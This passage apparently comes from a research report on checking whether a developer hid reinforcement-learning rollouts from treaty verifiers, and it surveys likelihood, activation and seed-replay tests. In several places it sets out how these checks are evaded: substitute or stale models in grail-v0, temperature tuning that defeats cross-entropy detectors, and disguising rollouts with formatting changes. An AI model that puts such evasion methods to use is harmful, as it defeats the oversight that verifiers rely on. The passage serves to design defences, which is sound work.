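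Of the checks already deployed, this token sampling check is the most similar to the likelihood test. It needs only the text, the prompt and the weights. Jaghouar and colleagues describe it in terms of the shape of the distribution, but a verifier could instead count unlikely tokens, as in the test that exposes the two-token writer. If tokens with a probability below 0.01 together hold 3 per cent of the probability at each position, 500 tokens sampled from the claimed model at temperature 1 should include about 15 of them, and a count of 40 would suggest that the text came from another source.

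The end-token rule has a weaker statistical basis. *Gumbel Substitution* (Fanucci and El Hassani, 2026) reports honest rollouts in which the end token had a probability of $6.6 \times 10^{-7}$. Plain sampling inevitably produces some unlikely endings. If the end token has a probability of 0.002 at every position, the text has a 63 per cent chance of stopping within 500 tokens, and the INTELLECT-2 rule would reject every text that did.

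The system also chose which problems each contributor had to answer, using a seed calculated from the contributor's address, the training step and the number of earlier submissions. This prevented contributors from picking easy problems or reusing old answers. If a file failed the checks, the system penalised the contributor and removed them from the pool.

### Two attacks on grail-v0

Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes a later network that trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model in six-minute rounds. Its activation check is smaller than TOPLOC's. For each tested token, the software takes the 32 largest activations, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and combines them with random coefficients into a four-byte number. A guess has at most a 0.16 per cent chance of falling within the tolerance. The validator tests 16 positions, so the chance of guessing them all is about one in $2^{148}$.

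Some contributors got around it by generating text with a smaller model and using the correct model only to produce the activations, as Ong and colleagues had warned. Others changed the first few tokens of an answer to include the solution, which left the model little to work out and made its answers much shorter.

The validators now also check the probabilities of the chosen tokens. Templar Research tried several statistics on these probabilities, including skewness and kurtosis, and found most too noisy. The most reliable was the 10th percentile, the value that a tenth of the probabilities fall below, with the median as a backup in harder cases. The validators calculate the 10th percentile for the whole rollout to catch a substitute model, and separately for the opening to catch edits there.

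This check produces occasional false alarms, so Templar Research treats its results more cautiously than activation failures. One bad activation proof leads to a ban of about two hours, but a low 10th percentile counts only if a significant fraction of a contributor's sampled rollouts have one. A verifier of training records would need the same caution and would want a much better estimate of the false-alarm rate before accusing a developer of breaking a treaty.

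If the activation proof is the only check, a contributor could sample from an old checkpoint and then run the text through the current one. This is the first grail-v0 attack with an old checkpoint as the substitute. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026), which uses the same proof with 7-billion-parameter models, states that the proof stops contributors from submitting rollouts from outdated or modified checkpoints. That claim is too strong unless the proof is combined with other checks.

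### Token-DiFR: replaying the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues close this gap by making the sampling repeatable. Most generation software adds a random number to each token's logit and outputs the token with the highest total. If the random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, each token comes up with exactly the probability that the model gives it. The random numbers depend on a seed, so a verifier who knows the seed can regenerate them, run the text through the model once, and work out which token should have come next at every position.

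Their score, Token-DiFR, measures how far the submitted token $t^*$ fell short of winning:

$$\delta = \max_i\,(\ell_i + T g_i) - (\ell_{t^*} + T g_{t^*}),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the logit of token $i$, $g_i$ is its random number and $T$ is the temperature. In the three-token model, the logits can be the log-probabilities −0.357, −1.609 and −2.303. Suppose the random numbers at temperature 1 are 0.1, 1.9 and 0.4. The totals are −0.257, 0.291 and −1.903, so the second token wins. If the provider submitted the second token, the score is zero, and if it submitted the first, the score is 0.548. A small gap could come from rounding, but a large one needs another explanation. The verifier averages the scores over many tokens, after capping extreme values.

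Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, generating up to 512 tokens for each of 2,000 prompts, or roughly a million tokens per model configuration. Some configurations were honest but used different chips or software, while others had a deliberate fault, such as 4-bit quantization, which stores the weights with less precision to save memory. In most honest configurations, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched the verifier's.

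For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the hardest of the three models, the AUROC for detecting 4-bit quantization was 0.71 with 10 tokens, 0.98 with 100 and above 0.999 with 300. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory required about 3,000 tokens to reach an AUROC of 0.998. The AUROC for detecting a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 was only 0.77 even with 10,000 tokens, because differences between machines running the model as claimed hid most of the change.

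The paper also reports average surprisal, so we can see how a likelihood score that doesn't use the seed would have done on the same text. The table gives the figures for Llama 3.1 8B. The reference configuration used temperature 1, top-p 0.95 and top-k 50, and the averages leave out the few tokens that the verifier's truncation would have excluded.

| Configuration | Tokens matching the verifier's | Average surprisal (nats) |
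|---|---|---|
| Reference | 99% | 0.50 |
| Reference settings on another type of chip | 99% | 0.51 |
| Different seed | 76% | 0.51 |
| 4-bit quantization | 92% | 0.56 |
| 4-bit quantization, temperature 0.89 | 93% | 0.46 |
| Temperature 1.1 | 97% | 0.62 |
| Top-p 0.85 | 97% | 0.37 |

Changing the seed barely changed the average surprisal, as expected, because the seed affects which text is sampled but not the probabilities. Three-quarters of the tokens still matched, because at many positions one token is nearly certain to be chosen whatever the random numbers are.

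Karvonen and colleagues used average surprisal, which they call cross-entropy, as a baseline. It needed roughly five to ten times more samples than Token-DiFR to detect some faults, including quantization. It did better on the small temperature change in Qwen3-30B-A3B, a change that shifts average surprisal directly. They recommend it as a fallback when the provider won't share its seeds.

They also showed how to defeat detectors based on cross-entropy. Quantization had raised Llama's average surprisal, so they lowered the quantized model's temperature until the average was close to the reference again. The cross-entropy detectors then did little better than chance, while Token-DiFR still worked. The experiment may slightly exaggerate this failure, because the tuning lowered the average too far, to 0.46 nats, and the experiment treated only increases as suspicious. A two-sided test might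 have detected the drop. But a more careful attacker could remove that difference too, and any test of the average alone would then fail.

### A live network in November 2026

Fanucci and El Hassani used the same idea in a network that trained a 9-billion-parameter model on 15.75 billion tokens from 161 contributor accounts. Their software publishes the random numbers before generation starts, and the trainer counts how often a contributor's token matches its own choice. The count excludes positions where one token has a probability of 0.99 or more. A rollout needs a match rate of at least 90 per cent to pass. In laboratory tests, honest contributors using the trainer's current weights scored about 99 per cent, and contributors using 4-bit weights scored about 85 per cent. Early in the live run, the checks stopped a contributor whose match rate on some rollouts was as low as 58 per cent.

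A forger could still exploit the gap between 99 and 90 per cent. By rough arithmetic, it could alter nearly 9 per cent of the uncertain tokens and stay above the limit, provided no single change was too implausible. Fanucci and El Hassani offer no general guarantee against this, but the trainer replaces every mismatched token with its own choice as the training target, which adds no overhead.

Their measurements also help with the problem of drift between checkpoints. They trained a model for 16 steps and scored earlier rollouts under later weights. The match rate was 98.7 per cent with no lag, 98.3 after one update, 97.0 after four and 94.9 after eight. The disagreement rate $d$ limits the total variation distance between the two models' next-token probabilities:

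$$\frac{d}{2-d} \le \mathrm{TV} \le d.$$

After eight updates, the average distance at uncertain positions was therefore between 2.6 and 5.1 per cent, including the effect of rounding. A checkpoint saved eight updates before a batch would still closely approximate the model that generated the batch, at least at the low learning rate in this experiment. These figures can't be extrapolated to a gap of hundreds of updates.

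Rounding differences between sampling and training software are a minor problem for a likelihood score. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) reports that the difference in a token's log-probability is small on average but can approach 1.0 for a few tokens, and that the most likely token occasionally changes. According to *MarginGate* (2026), such changes are rare and happen where the top candidates nearly tie. They matter when someone tries to reproduce a text exactly. Fanucci and El Hassani regenerated one rollout 128 times on the same card and got an identical text only 67 times. Average surprisal is much more stable. In Karvonen and colleagues' tests of Qwen3-30B-A3B, it was 0.27 nats in all five honest configurations, although the share of matching tokens ranged from 95 to almost 100 per cent.

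### Tests of the whole distribution that need no seed

Customers who pay for access to a model often can't see the provider's seeds. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a check designed for these customers. The auditor sends the provider a prompt and gets one response. The auditor then generates 100 responses to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, and scores all 101 by the average log-rank of their tokens. If 63 of the trusted responses score lower than the provider's response, the provider's response has a rank of 0.63. Random numbers break any ties.

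If the provider runs the same model with the same settings, its response is just another draw from the same distribution, so every rank is equally likely. Over many prompts, the ranks should spread evenly between 0 and 1. The auditor sorts the $n$ ranks as $r_{(1)} \le \dots \le r_{(n)}$ and measures their unevenness with the Cramér–von Mises statistic:

$$\omega^2 = \frac{1}{12n} + \sum_{i=1}^n\Big(\frac{2i-1}{2n} - r_{(i)}\Big)^2.$$

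The test estimates how scores should behave from the 100 trusted responses, so it doesn't need a formula. It works for any temperature or truncation that the auditor can reproduce. With enough samples, it would even detect the two-token writer, whose scores vary less than the model's, so they would cluster in the middle of the range.

An older approach is model equality testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin introduced and Zhu and colleagues used for comparison. It compares two collections of responses as strings of characters and doesn't need the model's probabilities. If $x$ and $x'$ are responses from the provider, $y$ and $y'$ are responses from the trusted copy, and $k$ measures the similarity of two strings, the difference is

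$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)].$$

This is zero when the two sources are identical, and it grows when responses from the same source resemble each other more than they resemble responses from the other source. To judge whether a result could be due to chance, the auditor shuffles the source labels many times and recalculates it.

Zhu and colleagues varied the share of responses that a dishonest provider replaced with output from a substitute model, from none to all, and averaged the detection rate over that range. Each test used 100 responses of at most 30 tokens. When the substitute was a 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B, the rank test averaged 0.64 and the string comparison 0.63. The figures were 0.59 and 0.50 for Mistral 7B, and 0.39 and 0.21 for Gemma 2 9B. Against 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma, the rank test averaged 0.05, the same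 as its false-alarm rate.

To apply the rank test to training samples, a verifier could take a committed prompt and answer, generate fresh answers to the same prompt from the preceding checkpoint, and see where the committed answer ranks among them. With 100 fresh answers per sample, checking 1 per cent of the rollouts would take as much generation as producing all of them did. Scoring only the first 30 tokens of each answer, as in the experiments, would take far less computation.

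The string comparison needs several answers to each prompt, which reinforcement learning often produces. INTELLECT-2, for example, generated 16 answers to each of 256 problems at every step. A prover that kept such groups together would also have to explain why its purchased dataset contained so many answers to the same question.

Drift would be a bigger obstacle for these strict tests than the computation they require. When Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned models on 500 examples, the rank test detected the change within the first pass through the data. If the preceding checkpoint were that far out of date, the tests would mistake genuine rollouts for external text.

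### Why reversing the incentives makes the problem harder

All these systems look for foreign text that someone has passed off as the model's own, whereas the test for undeclared reinforcement learning has to find the model's own text when a prover has passed it off as foreign. An INTELLECT-2 contributor loses if the probabilities look wrong, but a prover hiding its rollouts benefits if they do.

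A prover can make its samples look external more easily than a forger can make text pass as the model's, because far more texts fall outside the model's typical output than within it. In the three-token model there are about $5 \times 10^{47}$ possible texts of 100 tokens, and the typical output at temperature 1 covers roughly $e^{80.2}$ of them, or $7 \times 10^{34}$. If the verifier also knows the seed, only one text is correct, apart from rounding, and a forger has to produce that text or something very close to it.

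That might take little effort. In the Llama table, raising the temperature by 0.1 increased the average surprisal by 0.12 nats per token, and lowering top-p to 0.85 reduced it by 0.13. If the tokens varied independently, either change would put the average about four standard errors from the reference after 1,000 tokens. The standardised score would move less, since the entropy changes too. Karvonen and colleagues' attacker adjusted the temperature to bring a faulty model's average back to normal, and a prover could adjust it to push a genuine model's average away from normal. A verifier can respond by estimating the temperature, but the prover can also vary other settings.

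A prover could also disguise samples using the kinds of formatting and prompt differences that complicate ordinary audits. In one of Zhu and colleagues' audits, the string comparison flagged a provider in every trial because the provider's software dropped the space at the start of each response. Restoring the space cut the detection rate to 21 per cent. When Karvonen and colleagues audited five companies serving Llama 3.1 8B, two of those that differed more from the reference were using an older prompt template, which probably explained much of the difference. An auditor can ask the company about such details and correct for them, but a prover could introduce them deliberately, with almost no harm to training, and the verifier would have to find them.

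Shared seeds are the strongest tool in this section, but they depend on the generator's cooperation, which a prover posing as a buyer of data won't give. The verifier could still try to find the seed. If the prover's software used a 32-bit seed, there are about 4.3 billion values to try. The verifier can compute all the logits in one pass through the checkpoint, then regenerate the random numbers for each seed. If a wrong seed matches 76 per cent of tokens, as it did for Llama, and the matches are independent, the chance that it matches 97 per cent of a 500-token sample is below $10^{-37}$. Even after 4.3 billion attempts, a match that good would be almost conclusive evidence that the checkpoint generated the text.

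Nobody appears to have tried such a search. The verifier would need to know which generation software the prover used and how it assigned random numbers to tokens. A careful prover could defeat the search by drawing a much longer seed from a secure source and deleting it. The search might still catch a careless prover, and the evidence would be very hard to explain away.

Error rates are also harder to control in the reversed problem. The operator of a rollout network can run the correct model on trusted machines and set its threshold from the scores of honest output. A verifier looking for hidden rollouts needs a representative set of external text instead, which is much harder to assemble. A false alarm under a treaty could also turn into an international dispute, whereas one in grail-v0 costs a contributor two hours of income.

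The reversed problem is easier in one respect. A network operator needs to detect a contributor using an 8-bit copy of the right model, but a verifier looking for reinforcement learning does not, because a developer that samples from an 8-bit copy of its own model is still training on that model's output. The rank test's weakness against 8-bit copies would therefore do no harm. If the prover samples normally and does not try to hide it, separating its rollouts from human writing may be easier than separating a model from its quantized copy. The reversed problem is harder than the original if the prover adapts.

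A match should therefore count for more than a mismatch. If thousands of supposedly purchased samples closely fit the checkpoint's probabilities, that is strong evidence against the prover's claim that they were bought, because external text would rarely fit so well by accident. A mismatch is much weaker evidence for the claim, since a small change of settings could also cause one.

A disguise can harm the prover's training, because the training text differs from what its model would normally write. Fanucci and El Hassani trained a 2-billion-parameter model on rollouts from a deliberately distorted copy. Without a correction, training collapsed after 41 and 44 steps in two runs at a high learning rate, and after 184 steps in a run at a lower one. The usual corrections adjust each token's weight according to the probability that the sampler gave it, and a prover posing as a supervised trainer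 would struggle to hide this from a re-run. But these runs also penalised bad answers, and a prover that trains only on its successes might be less vulnerable. Milder distortion did no visible harm. With rollouts from an 8-bit copy that was four updates old, uncorrected training was still stable after 120 steps and earned slightly more reward than training with Gumbel substitution.

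## Llama-3.1-70B on its own text: telling it from other machine text

A close match with the checkpoint is strong evidence of self-generation only if external text rarely matches it as closely. Text from other language models is the hardest external text to rule out, because chat models often give similar answers to the same question. Nobody appears to have tested the standardised score on this comparison, but a similar experiment with Llama measured entropy.

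### Lower entropy on its own answers

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, collected answers to 20 simple prompts, such as "What causes earthquakes?", from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct and four other chat models (Qwen-2.5-72B, Gemma-2-27B, DeepSeek-67B and Yi-1.5-34B). They ran each answer through Llama in three formats: as the assistant's turn in a chat, as the user's turn, and as plain text without the markers that separate turns. They recorded the entropy of Llama's next-token probabilities at every position.

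In all three formats, Llama's entropy was lowest on its own answers, and the gap was largest in the assistant's turn. To check whether Llama's answers were just easier to predict than the others, Asvin G. and Lindsey repeated the measurement with each of the five models as the scorer. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's, which a general difference in predictability can't explain.

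The largest difference in the paper is between Llama's median entropy on its own chat output, 0.02 nats, and on web pages, 1.74 nats. An entropy of 0.02 nats corresponds to a choice between two tokens, one of which has a probability of about 0.997. This comparison is looser because the web pages also differed in subject and style and had no chat formatting, so authorship accounts for only part of the difference. Between answers to the same prompts, the gap was 0.1 to 0.4 nats for models of around 70 billion parameters. It was smaller in smaller models and essentially absent at 2 billion.

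These results don't show directly how the standardised score would behave, because the score subtracts entropy from surprisal. On Llama's own temperature-1 answers, surprisal and entropy are both low and the score stays near zero. On another model's answers, entropy is higher, but the experiment doesn't report the surprisal of the actual tokens. If surprisal rose by the same amount as entropy, the average score would be zero on those answers too.

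A second experiment suggests that surprisal rises more. Asvin G. and Lindsey added a single token to a fixed context and measured how the entropy changed at the next position. With $s$ for the surprisal of the added token, and $H$ and $H'$ for the entropy before and after it, they found

$$\frac{H'-H}{H} \approx a\,\frac{s-H}{H} + \beta .$$

The slope $a$ was similar for chats and web text, so in both, a token that was more surprising than expected raised the entropy that followed. The constant $\beta$ was strongly negative in chats and near zero elsewhere. If such surprising tokens explain the higher entropy on other models' answers, those answers contain excess surprisal and should score above zero. Asvin G. and Lindsey suspect that other cues, such as style, also play a part, so this prediction is only a plausible guess.

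A verifier could use entropy as a second measurement. It would use the preceding checkpoint to generate new answers to the committed prompts, then check whether the committed answers have equally low entropy. The format and system prompt would have to match those used to generate the committed answers. When Asvin G. and Lindsey had Llama write in one persona and then scored the text with a different persona in the system prompt, the entropy rose.

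External text is easier to detect when the model's predictions have low entropy. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 0.997 and its only alternative 0.003. An external writer who chooses the alternative 3 per cent of the time adds an average of 0.16 nats of excess surprisal per token, so the average score after 100 such tokens is 4.9.

### Base models and later stages of training

The base version of Llama-3.1-70B showed almost no gap between the Instruct version's answers and those of other models. This doesn't quite test a base model on its own text, because the Instruct version wrote the answers. OLMo-3 is an open model with published checkpoints from each stage of training, so it allows a better test. Asvin G. and Lindsey had each checkpoint of the 32-billion-parameter version score its own text and text from the other models.

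The OLMo-3 base model had no gap. After supervised fine-tuning on example answers, a gap appeared in the assistant's turn, but in the other two formats the checkpoint had higher entropy on its own text. The next stage, direct preference optimisation on pairs of better and worse answers, produced a gap in all three formats. Reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then widened the gap modestly.

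A base model can assign lower surprisal to human text than to its own output, so low surprisal can suggest the wrong author. Cao, Valiant and Liang (2025), in *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models*, gave base models the first 128 tokens of Wikipedia passages, stories and programs and had them generate the rest. The models' entropy on their own continuations was well above their average surprisal on the human originals, and the gap grew with length. On prose, the gap was about as large for models with 70 billion parameters as for much smaller ones, but on code it was smaller for the larger models. Instruction tuning lowered the entropy and raised the surprisal of human text, and in the largest models the entropy fell below that surprisal.

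The standardised score has a different problem with base models. Pre-training minimises the average surprisal of mostly human text, and it can sharpen or flatten all the model's predictions by rescaling the last layer. If it has found the best scale, the derivative in the temperature estimate is zero at temperature 1. The average surprisal of new text of the same kind then equals the average entropy on that text, so human writing scores near zero on average. This agrees with Mikhaylovskiy's finding that human text has an estimated temperature close to 1.

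A verifier testing a base model would therefore need more than the average score. It could use DMAP to check the full distribution of token choices, or measure how much scores vary between samples. The scores should have a variance of about one for the model's own text, and probably a higher variance for human text.

The test should work best after post-training, once the model assigns low likelihood to human text and high likelihood to its own. This helps a verifier because reinforcement learning usually comes late in training. But a developer can also apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, and the first rollouts would then come from a model with no gap between the two likelihoods.

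### Perplexity of human, machine and self-generated answers

Research on fine-tuning includes direct measurements of surprisal, because developers want to know which answers a model learns from most easily. *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (Ren, Wu and Liu, 2024) compared the perplexity of answers from people, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet under two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-2-13B. It also included each small model's own answers, after GPT-4 had corrected the mistakes with as few changes as possible. The table gives the average for each set.

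| Task | Scoring model | Human | GPT-4 | Claude | Own, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Mistral | 4.54 | 2.35 | 2.36 | 1.67 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 | 3.27 | 2.30 | 2.04 | 2.22 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | Mistral | 51.3 | 6.35 | 4.02 | 3.80 |
| Common-sense questions (ECQA) | Llama 2 | 12.0 | 5.33 | 3.51 | 3.62 |
| Python problems (MBPP) | Mistral | 7.78 | 3.42 | – | 2.82 |
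| Python problems (MBPP) | Llama 2 | 4.74 | 3.33 | – | 3.44 |

Human answers had the highest perplexity in every row. The difference was largest for the common-sense questions, which Ren and colleagues attribute partly to there being more ways to explain an answer in prose. The perplexities of the machine answers were much closer together. Under Llama 2, Claude's answers to the mathematics and common-sense questions had lower perplexity than Llama's own corrected answers, and so did GPT-4's Python solutions. A verifier who assumed that the text with the lowest perplexity was self-generated would have been wrong in all three cases. The corrections may have made Llama's answers look slightly less like its own, but real training data often contains edits too.

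Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning*, used uncorrected answers and found a wider gap. They scored three versions of each answer with Llama 3 8B Instruct. On MBPP, the average perplexity was 4.83 for the reference answers, 1.69 for Llama's rephrased versions of them and 1.16 for answers that Llama generated itself. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the figures were 2.45, 2.11 and 1.34. The self-generated answers had lower perplexity partly because Wu and colleagues sampled them at a temperature of 0.7 and kept only those that agreed with the reference.

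Llama also wrote the rephrased answers, but it had the reference answer in its prompt. If the verifier has that prompt too, rephrased answers sampled at temperature 1 should score near zero. The verifier would then correctly conclude that the model chose the words, even though a person had solved the problem. If the developer simply trains on all the rephrased answers, the training is closer to supervised learning than to reinforcement learning.

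### Comparing candidate generators

Both fine-tuning studies use one fixed model to score different texts, whereas the verifier has one text and wants to know which of several models wrote it. In theory, if model A wrote the text at temperature 1, A gives it a higher log-probability on average than any other model B does. The average difference per token is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of A from B. The model that wrote the text won't necessarily have the lowest entropy on it, because a model with very sharp predictions could have the lowest entropy on every model's text.

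Ren and colleagues didn't set out to identify authors, but their averages over five tasks allow a rough trial:

| Author of the answers | Perplexity under Mistral | Perplexity under Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, corrected by GPT-4 | 2.47 | 3.32 |
| Llama 2, corrected by GPT-4 | 3.51 | 2.75 |
| GPT-4 | 3.81 | 3.58 |

Each small model assigns lower perplexity to its own answers than the other model does, so picking the model with the lower perplexity identifies the author in the first two rows. In the third row, Llama 2 has slightly lower perplexity, but neither model wrote the text. These perplexities are averages over whole datasets, and the two models tokenize text differently, so the trial is weak evidence about single samples. A proper comparison should use the log-probability of the complete text, with the temperature fitted separately for each model.

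*Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) derives how much text it takes to decide which of two models predicts it better. The method adds up the log-probability ratio token by token and stops when the total reaches an upper threshold $A_{\text{th}}$ or a lower one $B_{\text{th}}$. If model A is better by $\Delta L$ nats per token, the expected number of tokens is

$$\mathbb{E}[N] = \frac{(1-\beta)\ln A_{\text{th}} + \beta\ln B_{\text{th}}}{\Delta L},$$

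where $\beta$ is the chance of wrongly choosing B. With the standard thresholds for a 1 per cent error rate in each direction, the numerator is 4.5 nats. A difference of 0.3 nats, roughly what separates Mistral from Llama 2 on Mistral's answers, takes about 15 tokens. A difference of 0.001 takes 4,500. Real text may need more, since two models often agree for long stretches and differ at only a few tokens.

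The candidates should not include the checkpoint saved after training on the samples. Training has raised the probability of those samples, so this checkpoint would often fit them best regardless of which model generated them.

### Synthetic data, sibling models and distillation

A developer may honestly declare that it trained on answers from another company's model. Ren and colleagues' figures suggest that such answers are less surprising than human ones, so the score will probably move down from the human level towards zero. It may fall below zero if the other model writes very predictably. Comparing candidates should separate this text from the checkpoint's own output if the verifier can obtain the other model's probabilities. If that model is closed, the verifier would have to fit a substitute to samples of its output.

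The verifier can't rely on putting an example of the checkpoint's own style in the prompt to reveal that another model wrote the text. Ren, Chen and Liu (2025), in *Efficient Response Generation Strategy Selection for Fine-Tuning Large Language Models*, found that step-by-step answers can have low perplexity even when the scoring model would rarely answer that way. They tried to correct for this by adding one of the scoring model's own answers to a different question to the prompt. This raised the perplexity of Claude's answers from 1.96 to 2.45 for Mistral on GSM8K, but lowered it from 3.14 to 2.90 for Qwen2.5 on a tool-use task.

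Text from an earlier version of the developer's model is harder to distinguish from the current version's text. In the three-token example, if the original model generates the text and the slightly trained one scores it, the average score is 1.2 after 100 tokens and 12 after 10,000. If a sharper sibling model generates the text, the score moves in the opposite direction. In both cases, a single short sample will usually score between −3 and 3.

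Comparing candidates still works if the prover hands over the sibling's weights. The divergence in this example is 0.0065 nats per token, so the sequential test needs about 700 tokens, which the verifier could get by pooling samples. But the preceding checkpoint only approximates the model that generated a rollout. If the sibling is no further from the checkpoint than the model ordinarily drifts during the segment, choosing the candidate that fits better may give the wrong answer.

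It's also unclear whether flagging such text would be a mistake. Reinforcement learning often uses rollouts that are a few updates old, and text from an earlier checkpoint is a more extreme case. A rule would need to define how different two sets of weights must be before one model's output counts as external data for the other. Otherwise a prover could change the weights slightly, sample from the altered copy and claim that the text came from a sibling model.

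Distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher's text, causes a false alarm that gets worse as training succeeds. At first, the teacher's text can score well above or below zero. As the student learns to predict that text, the average score of new teacher samples approaches zero, by the same reasoning as for pre-training. This happens sooner if the student starts as a close relative of the teacher.

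As long as the two models differ, the teacher should still fit its own text better than the student does. The amount of text needed to detect this is inversely proportional to the remaining divergence. A verifier could therefore test less text by using the first segments of a distillation run, when teacher and student differ most. It could also check how the scores change over the run, since scores for distilled text should move towards zero from one segment to the next, while scores for rollouts sampled at temperature 1 should start at zero.

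### Machine text on the web

A developer can unintentionally train on a lot of machine text. Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and corrected the results for the detectors' errors. They estimate that, excluding pages with very little text, about 24 per cent of pages in August 2026 contained text that AI had generated or edited. The share was 33 per cent for pages only in English and about 6 per cent for government sites. The overall share has grown by 8 percentage points a year since January 2025.

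He, Govindan and colleagues (2026), in *DeGenTWeb*, counted websites instead of pages. They classified 20.9 per cent of the English-language sites they sampled from January to July 2026 as mostly machine-written. They consider this a lower bound, because their detector misses text from the newest models.

Machine-written pages are probably less surprising to the checkpoint than human ones, which lowers the score. The missing prompts partly offset this and spread the scores out. Comparing candidates should help with a large sample, because many models wrote these pages and the best fit would change from page to page, while the checkpoint would consistently be the best fit for a set of rollouts. The main exception is a developer with a popular chatbot, since a fresh crawl will contain the chatbot's output and the checkpoint may be a direct descendant of that chatbot.

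### Memorised and repeated passages

Memorised text can be as predictable as text the model generated itself. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025). They gave a model 50 tokens from a book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50 exactly. They counted the passage as extractable if that probability was at least one in 1,000. At that threshold, the average surprisal is $\ln(1000)/50 = 0.14$ nats per token, or a perplexity of 1.15, which is almost the same as the perplexity of Llama 3 8B's own Python answers.

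Most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorised *1984* and the first *Harry Potter* book almost entirely. Given only the first few words of *Harry Potter*, it reproduced nearly the whole book.

Memorisation pushes the score below zero, but the most thoroughly memorised passages can end up close to zero again. Suppose the model gives the correct next token a probability of $p$ at every position and a single alternative the rest. After $n$ tokens of the memorised text, the score is

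$$z = -\sqrt{\frac{n(1-p)}{p}}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, a 100-token passage scores −3.3. With $p = 0.99$, it scores only −1.0, and the score stays between −3 and 3 up to about 890 tokens. The expected and observed surprise are both close to zero, so the passage looks like an ordinary sample.

Comparing candidate models may not help distinguish text the checkpoint memorised from text it generated, and it can make a false attribution look stronger. If several models have memorised a passage, they all assign it high likelihood and the comparison is inconclusive. If only the checkpoint has memorised it, the checkpoint will assign it a far higher likelihood than any other candidate, just as it would if it had generated the text. Searching public books and web archives for the passage is more reliable.

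Passages that the developer repeats during training cause a milder version of this problem. The model has already trained on them, so their surprisal is lower the second time, which is what the memorisation test measures. The verifier can find exact repeats by comparing hashes and measure their surprisal with the checkpoint from before their first use, which removes the effect of repetition within the run.

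### Formulaic code and masked tokens

Code contains many lines that leave the writer little choice, such as import statements, closing brackets and licence notices. Surprisal and entropy are both close to zero on these lines, whoever wrote them, so the sample contains little information and its score moves towards zero. Suppose only ten positions in a 500-token file are uncertain, with the probabilities from the three-token model. A writer who chooses uniformly at those ten positions scores 2.8 on average, compared with 19.8 if all 500 were uncertain. A test that flags scores between −3 and 3 would usually flag this file.

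Other candidate models would predict the same brackets and imports, so comparing the models adds little. The verifier could instead require a minimum total variance $\sum_t V_t$ before reaching a verdict, and pool files from the same source until they meet it. Not all code is this predictable. The human-written Python solutions scored by Ren et al. and Wu et al. had average perplexities between 4.7 and 7.8, well above those of machine-written solutions.

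One training technique could make human text look more predictable than it is. Wu and colleagues found that models forget less during fine-tuning if the developer skips the tokens to which the model assigns the lowest probability. They usually skipped every token with a probability below 0.4, which removed 20 to 24 per cent of the tokens. If the verifier scored only the tokens used for training, the score for human text would be much too low, because its least predictable tokens would be missing. The verifier should therefore score every token in each answer, including the skipped ones, but not the prompt.

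### False positives depend on the declared data

All of these cases change the false-positive rate, so a rate measured on one kind of text may be badly wrong for another. Visokay and colleagues set their main detector to flag 1 per cent of human text in benchmark datasets, and ran it on web pages from before 2022, when there was very little machine text online. It flagged 4.5 per cent of the pages that were only in English and 28.5 per cent of those that combined English with another language. In a sample of 20,100 pages, it flagged 1,593 and a commercial detector flagged 2.

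He et al. reduced false alarms by leaving out short pages, pages without normal prose and pages that mostly repeated other parts of the site. When their system accepted any English page, it misclassified at most 1.7 per cent of human-written sites in nine out of ten trials. Leaving those pages out lowered this to 0.12 per cent. The sites that still caused errors included one that hosted the Bible and an HP shop with repeated disclaimers.

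These systems separate machine text from human text, so their error rates don't carry over to the likelihood test. But the test is sensitive to many of the same features, and its false-positive rate also changes as the model trains. The verifier therefore needs reference texts that closely match the declared data, and has to rescore them under each checkpoint it uses. If the developer says it bought GPT-4 answers to chemistry questions, the reference set should contain fresh GPT-4 answers to similar questions, because human-written chemistry textbooks would make the test look more accurate than it is.

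Old web pages are a convenient source of human text but a poor reference for a recent crawl that is one-quarter machine-written. The model is also more likely to have memorised them. The verifier could instead collect pages itself from the same months as the crawl.

A reference set can also be less informative than its size suggests. Visokay and colleagues found that false alarms cluster within websites, probably because pages on a site share a template. A thousand pages from ten sites may therefore provide little more information than ten independent pages. The verifier should count the separate sources it has tested, especially when looking for a small share of rollouts in a large dataset.

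A prover could also exploit these differences. If it labels its rollouts as boilerplate code or bilingual product pages, a high rate of flagged samples will look normal for that category. The verifier should first check that the samples match their declared category, and give less weight to a clean result in any category where the test can't distinguish known external text from the checkpoint's own output.

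## DeepSeek-R1 and best-of-n selection: self-generated samples after filtering

A developer disguising reinforcement learning as supervised training would generate many outputs from the model, train on the high-scoring ones with the ordinary supervised loss, and repeat. The model still wrote those samples, but after filtering they are no longer random draws from it, so the derivation behind the standardised score does not strictly apply. A bigger problem for the test than filtering is that the developer may train a different copy of the model from the one that wrote the samples, as DeepSeek did with R1.

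### Training only on the successes

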